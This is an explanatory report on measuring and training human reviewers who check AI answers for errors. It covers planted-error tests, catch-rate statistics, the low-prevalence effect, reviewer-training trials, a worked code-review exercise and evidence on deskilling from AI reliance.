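Maintainers saw several fixes for the same bug, so METR also checked whether the order of the patches affected the verdicts. It found no sign that the maintainers became harsher or more lenient. A tester who reuses one question with different planted errors should do the same check, or give each version to a different reviewer.

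### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but a different set of 20 errors could easily have produced 12 or 16 catches. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit the result at 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from 48% to 85%, so they might miss about half of all errors of this kind or only about one in seven. If they had caught 56 of 80, which is also 70%, the interval would be 59% to 79%.

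A second reviewer who catches 10 of the same 20 errors may be no worse than the first. Only the errors that one reviewer caught and the other missed help to tell them apart. Even if the first reviewer caught those 10 and four more, the difference could be due to chance. When two equally good reviewers differ on four errors, one of them will have caught all four one time in eight, which is as often as four coin tosses all land the same way.

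Untouched answers matter just as much. If the first reviewer flags 2 of 20 untouched answers, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 3% to 30%. In work where 10% of answers are wrong, between about a fifth and nearly three quarters of the reviewer's flags would then be correct, which is too wide a range for an employer to plan much around.

These intervals also assume that the items are independent. Trojan-Bench has 48 proofs but only six problems, so a critic that handles one problem well may do well on all the proofs based on it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* allows for this by drawing whole papers at random, with repeats, and recalculating the catch rate 2,000 times to see how much it varies. It is usually better to plant one error in each of 40 answers than ten errors in each of four.

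### Estimating errors that nobody planted

If two reviewers check the same material separately, a tester can estimate how many natural errors it contains. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests that they catch about half of all errors. If their 10 finds are half of the errors, there are about 20 in all:

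N ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in the next catch.

The estimate works only if the two reviewers err independently, and they often don't. If the material also contains ten omissions that neither reviewer knows enough to notice, their lists stay the same and the estimate is still 20, but the true number is 30. Two reviewers with the same training are likely to share such gaps, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. Pairing reviewers from different specialties should help.

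The method is also useful for checking supposedly verified answers before a test. If two experts each find several errors in the batch but hardly any of the same ones, the batch probably contains many more.

### People miss more when errors are rare

A test usually contains far more errors than ordinary work, which can make reviewers look better than they are. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

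Experts show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

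Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to flag anything. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, catches and false alarms both fall when targets are rare, and people decide more quickly that nothing is there. Their threshold for flagging has risen. If a reviewer's d′ stays at 1.13 while their false-alarm rate drops from 10% to 2%, their catch rate drops from 44% to 18%, even though they can tell right from wrong as well as before. But searchers also look at fewer objects when targets are rare, so they may be checking less carefully too.

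All of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures or scenes. Reviewing an answer takes longer and involves more deliberate steps, which might weaken the effect. But the tedium of reading dozens of correct answers might strengthen it. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to assume that a test full of errors overestimates the share of errors a reviewer will catch in daily work.

A test can avoid this problem by making errors as rare as they are in practice, but it then takes a long time. If 5% of answers are wrong, a test with 20 planted errors needs 400 answers, which take 100 hours to review at 15 minutes each. A compromise is to measure d′ with a short test that contains many errors, then plant a few errors in normal work over several months, as Evans and colleagues did, to see how far the catch rate drops.

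Planting errors in daily work doesn't necessarily make people catch more, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases improved detection no more than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in another study helped. That remedy interrupted the work with bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms.

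A tester who slips errors into real work must keep a list of them and remove every one before anyone relies on the answers or trains a model on them.

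## How to train a reviewer

The best direct evidence on training reviewers comes from a trial at the medical journal *BMJ*. Schroter, Black and colleagues randomised 607 of the journal's peer reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package based on the same material, or no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004) reports the main results, and *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) examines the individual errors.

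Everyone received the same three papers about clinical trials, each with nine major errors planted in it. They reviewed the first before the training, the second two or three months after it, and the third about six months later. Across all three groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 | In paper 3 |
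|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

At first, trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained reviewers. By the third paper the gap had shrunk to about half an error, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and for making several comparisons. Both groups' averages rose, but the untrained group's rose more, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the trained reviewers forgot what they had learned. The third paper may have been easier, or the first two may have served as practice.

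Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of a 2023 review of ten trials, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. On average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7. Cochrane rates this evidence, from a single trial with 418 reviewers, as low certainty. The trial is almost certainly the *BMJ* one, because *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review, gives 418 as the smallest number who reviewed any of the three *BMJ* papers, and Cochrane's averages match the results for paper 3. The review therefore adds no independent support. But its 95% interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90 errors, which excludes zero, so a small benefit may well have lasted.

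The self-taught group clearly remained more likely to recommend rejection. On the third paper, 91% of them did, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer for every test paper, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better judgement and how much from greater strictness.

The trainees' own opinions were no help in judging the course. About four in five expected their reviews to improve.

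### Why short courses do little

The *BMJ* course taught a general method for appraising clinical trials. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to groups. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had spotted it. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about the study's context as ones editors shouldn't expect reviewers to catch.

A one-day course can teach someone to ask how patients got into each group, but not what earlier research on the same subject found. The test papers were also outside the reviewers' specialties. Arthur's *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, a small preliminary study, found a similar difference, with reviewers better at catching errors of method than errors in the underlying knowledge. So lack of knowledge probably explains part of the poor result, though the trial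 didn't test this. Some reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

General courses about AI may have the same limit. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

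Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment. If their work on the other three cases was unaffected, the drop on the cases with planted errors was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't prevent the drop.

Training in the field itself may protect people better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, found that residents at the higher level of radiology training had about 91% lower odds of being biased by the AI's estimates. The study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

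*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of four trials, found no overall improvement in review quality from workshops, mentoring, or sending reviewers the editor's rating of their work, though results varied widely between the trials. A reviewer can't learn which error they missed from a rating of 3 out of 5.

Results were more encouraging on a narrower task. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers trained to use an online checklist for reports of clinical trials detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The checklist may account for most of the difference, since the study didn't test the checklist and the training separately.

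### A training sequence

It seems better to train reviewers on specific errors from their own field. A reasonable course would begin with past failures and go on to pairs of similar cases. Trainees would then plant errors, practise with feedback and discuss their disagreements. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

#### Past failures

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people where GPT-3.5, an old model, tended to fail. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the model to answer each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting when it would be wrong, and the average improvement was large. The study had no control group, so seeing the questions a second time may have contributed to the improvement.

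The lesson also did some harm. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People seem to have applied the failure descriptions to questions they didn't fit. An earlier study found that the same descriptions didn't help people answer questions more accurately when they had a language model's help. This makes sense, because knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't tell you the right answer.

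Stringham and colleagues suggest two measures for choosing which failures to teach. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it.

Suppose a trainer has 200 medical answers, 40 of them wrong. Twenty-four concern drugs that the kidneys clear, and 12 of those are wrong. This pattern covers 30% of the errors (12/40), and its error ratio, the ratio of wrong answers to right ones, is 1 (12/12). Another 180 answers, some of them the same ones, concern patients with more than one illness, and 36 of those are wrong. That pattern covers 90% of the errors, but its error ratio is only 0.25 (36/144). The kidney pattern is more useful to teach because it narrows the reviewer's search, while the other includes almost every answer. Neither measure accounts for harm,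 so the trainer should also include rare failures that could kill someone.

#### Pairs that differ in one condition

Pairs may prevent the mistake that Stringham's participants made, because they show where a pattern stops applying. A trainee might judge the advice "start metformin" for a patient with an eGFR of 44, where it is wrong, and then for the same patient at 46, where it is right. A trainee who trusts or distrusts everything will get one of the two cases wrong, so getting both right requires knowing where the boundary lies.

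That reasoning supports using pairs, but it isn't evidence from a trial. The trainer should also mix the two cases in with others, because a trainee who sees them side by side can spot what changed without knowing whether it matters.

#### Planting errors

A trainee can practice by planting a boundary error in a correct answer. To do this, the trainee has to work out which conditions the answer depends on and which of them can fail. Reviewers do mostly the same work when they look for boundary errors. A colleague can then try to find the planted error, and an expert can confirm that it is an error.

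The nearest evidence comes from *Deliberate Error-Based Learning in Dental Radiography*, which found no significant advantage for lessons built on deliberate errors over ordinary teaching. But more than 90% of the students' X-ray images were acceptable or better beforehand, which left little room for improvement. Taking an X-ray is also quite different from judging an answer, so the value of this exercise for reviewers remains unknown.

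#### Practice with immediate feedback

The most relevant evidence comes from radiology. An earlier study found that radiologists in Vietnam often missed a type of breast cancer that shows up as a star-shaped mass. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (2021), Trieu, Lewis and colleagues gave 25 of these radiologists a practice set of 60 cases. Twenty-two showed cancer, including 19 of the type they tended to miss. As soon as a radiologist finished the set, the software showed them their errors case by case. The radiologists then read 60 new and harder cases.

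After less than three hours of practice, the radiologists caught about 60% of star-shaped masses, up from about 50%. But their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, fell by 18.5%.

Some of the improvement may therefore have been a lower threshold for calling something cancer. The two overall measures of accuracy give conflicting evidence on this. The measure of how well radiologists separate cancer cases from healthy ones at any threshold fell by 5.4%, while the one that also gives credit for marking the right place rose by 11%. The study had no control group, so it's hard to tell how much the radiologists learned. Trieu and colleagues note that they hadn't chosen the healthy cases with false alarms in mind. A course for reviewers of AI answers should include correct answers that look suspicious, and give feedback on wrong objections as well as on missed errors.

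Breast screening programmes in Australia and New Zealand have used test sets from the same system for more than a decade, with promising results. *Look how far we have come*, a review of that work, reports that 83% of radiologists who used the sets regularly improved at finding lesions. Improvement on the tests was also associated with better results in clinical audits. The tests may not have caused all of this, because keen radiologists may both take more tests and improve more at work.

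The practice set needn't be huge. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* found that people learned as much from repeated images as from an equal number of new ones. It recommends that, as far as possible, each type of case appear about as often in training as in practice, and notes that even a few examples can over-represent a rare disease. Repetition probably works less well for written answers, because a trainee can remember which answers were wrong.

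#### Group sessions on disagreements

In a group session, trainees who gave different verdicts on an answer compare the errors they found before they argue about how severe those errors are, as working reviewers should.

Agreement alone shouldn't be the goal of the session, since a group can agree on the wrong verdict. There is also little evidence on training reviewers to agree. Cochrane found one trial, with 41 grant reviewers, in which individual feedback on their scoring had little or no effect on agreement. Discussing an answer in a group is different from individual feedback and might work better.

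### A worked exercise

This exercise is for code reviewers. The question is "How can my shop's website work out a customer's age in whole years from their date of birth? We use it to decide who can buy alcohol." The minimum age is 18.

The verified answer is "Subtract the year of birth from the current year. If today's month and day come before the month and day of birth, subtract one more."

**Answer with a planted error:** "Subtract the year of birth from the current year. If today's month comes before the month of birth, subtract one more."

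The edited answer fails only on dates in the customer's birth month that come before the birthday. For a typical birthday, that is about 15 days a year, or 4% of the time. A trainee who tries ten random dates will therefore miss the error about two times in three.

The reviewer is expected to find a case such as a customer born on 20 June 2008 who visits the shop on 10 June 2026. The years differ by 18 and the month is the same, so the answer gives the customer's age as 18, but the customer is 17. The shop could sell alcohol to someone up to 30 days too early, and nobody would notice, because 18 is a believable age. The smallest correction is to compare the day as well as the month.

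The trainer can prepare feedback for the most likely responses:

| Trainee's response | Feedback |
|---|---|
| "Correct." | Try 10 June for someone born on 20 June. Which part of the date does the answer ignore? |
| "It goes wrong around birthdays." | You may have found it. Give a date of birth, a date of visit, and both ages. |
| "It fails in June for someone born in July." | It doesn't. June comes before July, so the answer subtracts one, which is right. |
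| "It doesn't mention people born on 29 February." | A fair point, but the verified answer doesn't either. Both need a rule for years without that date, and countries differ on it. This isn't the planted error. |
| "Born 20 June 2008, visiting 10 June 2026: it gives 18 and should give 17." | Right. Now say how serious that is for this shop. |

Some trainees should get the verified answer instead, so that they can't succeed by always assuming there must be a mistake. The same fault should also come back later in a different form. For example, the answer "To count the full months someone has worked here, count the months from the starting month to the current one" gives two months for someone who started on 20 January and is still there on 10 March, but they have worked only one full month. A trainee who accepts this answer has learned the birthday example but hasn't learned to look for partly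 finished periods.

### Choosing reviewers in the first place

Published studies of AI answers mostly describe their reviewers by credentials, such as the QEDBench graders' PhD-level training or the Python experience of OpenAI's contractors. These requirements are sensible, but they don't show how many boundary errors a particular reviewer will miss.

*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers at one medical journal with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the background factors, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, failed to predict better reviews. However, Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked longer training in statistics and epidemiology to better reviewing. The findings suggest that experts with longer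 CVs should still be tested. They don't suggest that a journal could do without experts, since all these reviewers were already qualified.

Attitude and understanding of the task matter as well. Stringham and colleagues first tried recruiting paid participants online. In a pilot with six people, some gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the instructions. After rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses, and they recruited doctoral students and their friends instead.

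An employer who tests reviewers before and after a course should also limit the comparison to people who took both tests, because the average can rise when weaker reviewers drop out. In the *BMJ* trial, people who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, while those who stayed had found 2.67. The average for everyone was 2.58, so the dropouts alone would have raised it to 2.67.

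Much less seems to be public about the specialists AI companies pay to produce training data. It would be useful to know how many applicants the companies reject, how long they train the rest, and what share of planted errors their reviewers catch.

### Whether relying on AI erodes the knowledge reviewers need

People who let AI do most of their work may stop practising the skills they need to check it. The most discussed evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The study covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In the three months before their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4%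 in examinations done without AI.

The study's results call for caution. It compared two periods without randomising anyone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics pointed out that the patients differed between the periods in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas per examination, didn't fall significantly.

A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

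| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards. But the results don't rule out a fairly large loss. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as big as the one in Poland.

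The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The AI group scored 17% lower, or about two grade points, and hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster.

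Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use. In the three where people kept thinking about the code, for instance by having the AI write it and then asking questions until they understood it, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, including leaving everything to the AI, they ranged from 24% to 39%. People chose their own pattern, though, and those who ask more questions may learn more anyway. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, later performance similarly depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they asked for help.

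Both experiments were short, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that results of this kind don't establish a lasting loss. The experiments also measured people's failure to gain skills, which is a different problem from experts losing skills they already had. The immediate concern is therefore new reviewers, who may never learn the field well enough to notice what an answer leaves out. Judging an answer before reading an AI critic's comments is also a way for them to learn.

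*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a trial that could show more clearly whether checking tools weaken reviewers' skills. An organisation would give a tool to its teams in random order and regularly test everyone without it. If skills fell after a team got the tool, and kept falling the longer the team had it, the tool would be the likely cause. Some people, chosen at random, would also get extra practice, to see whether it prevents the loss. Any company about to introduce an AI critic could run a small version of the trial, using the same planted errors it uses for training.
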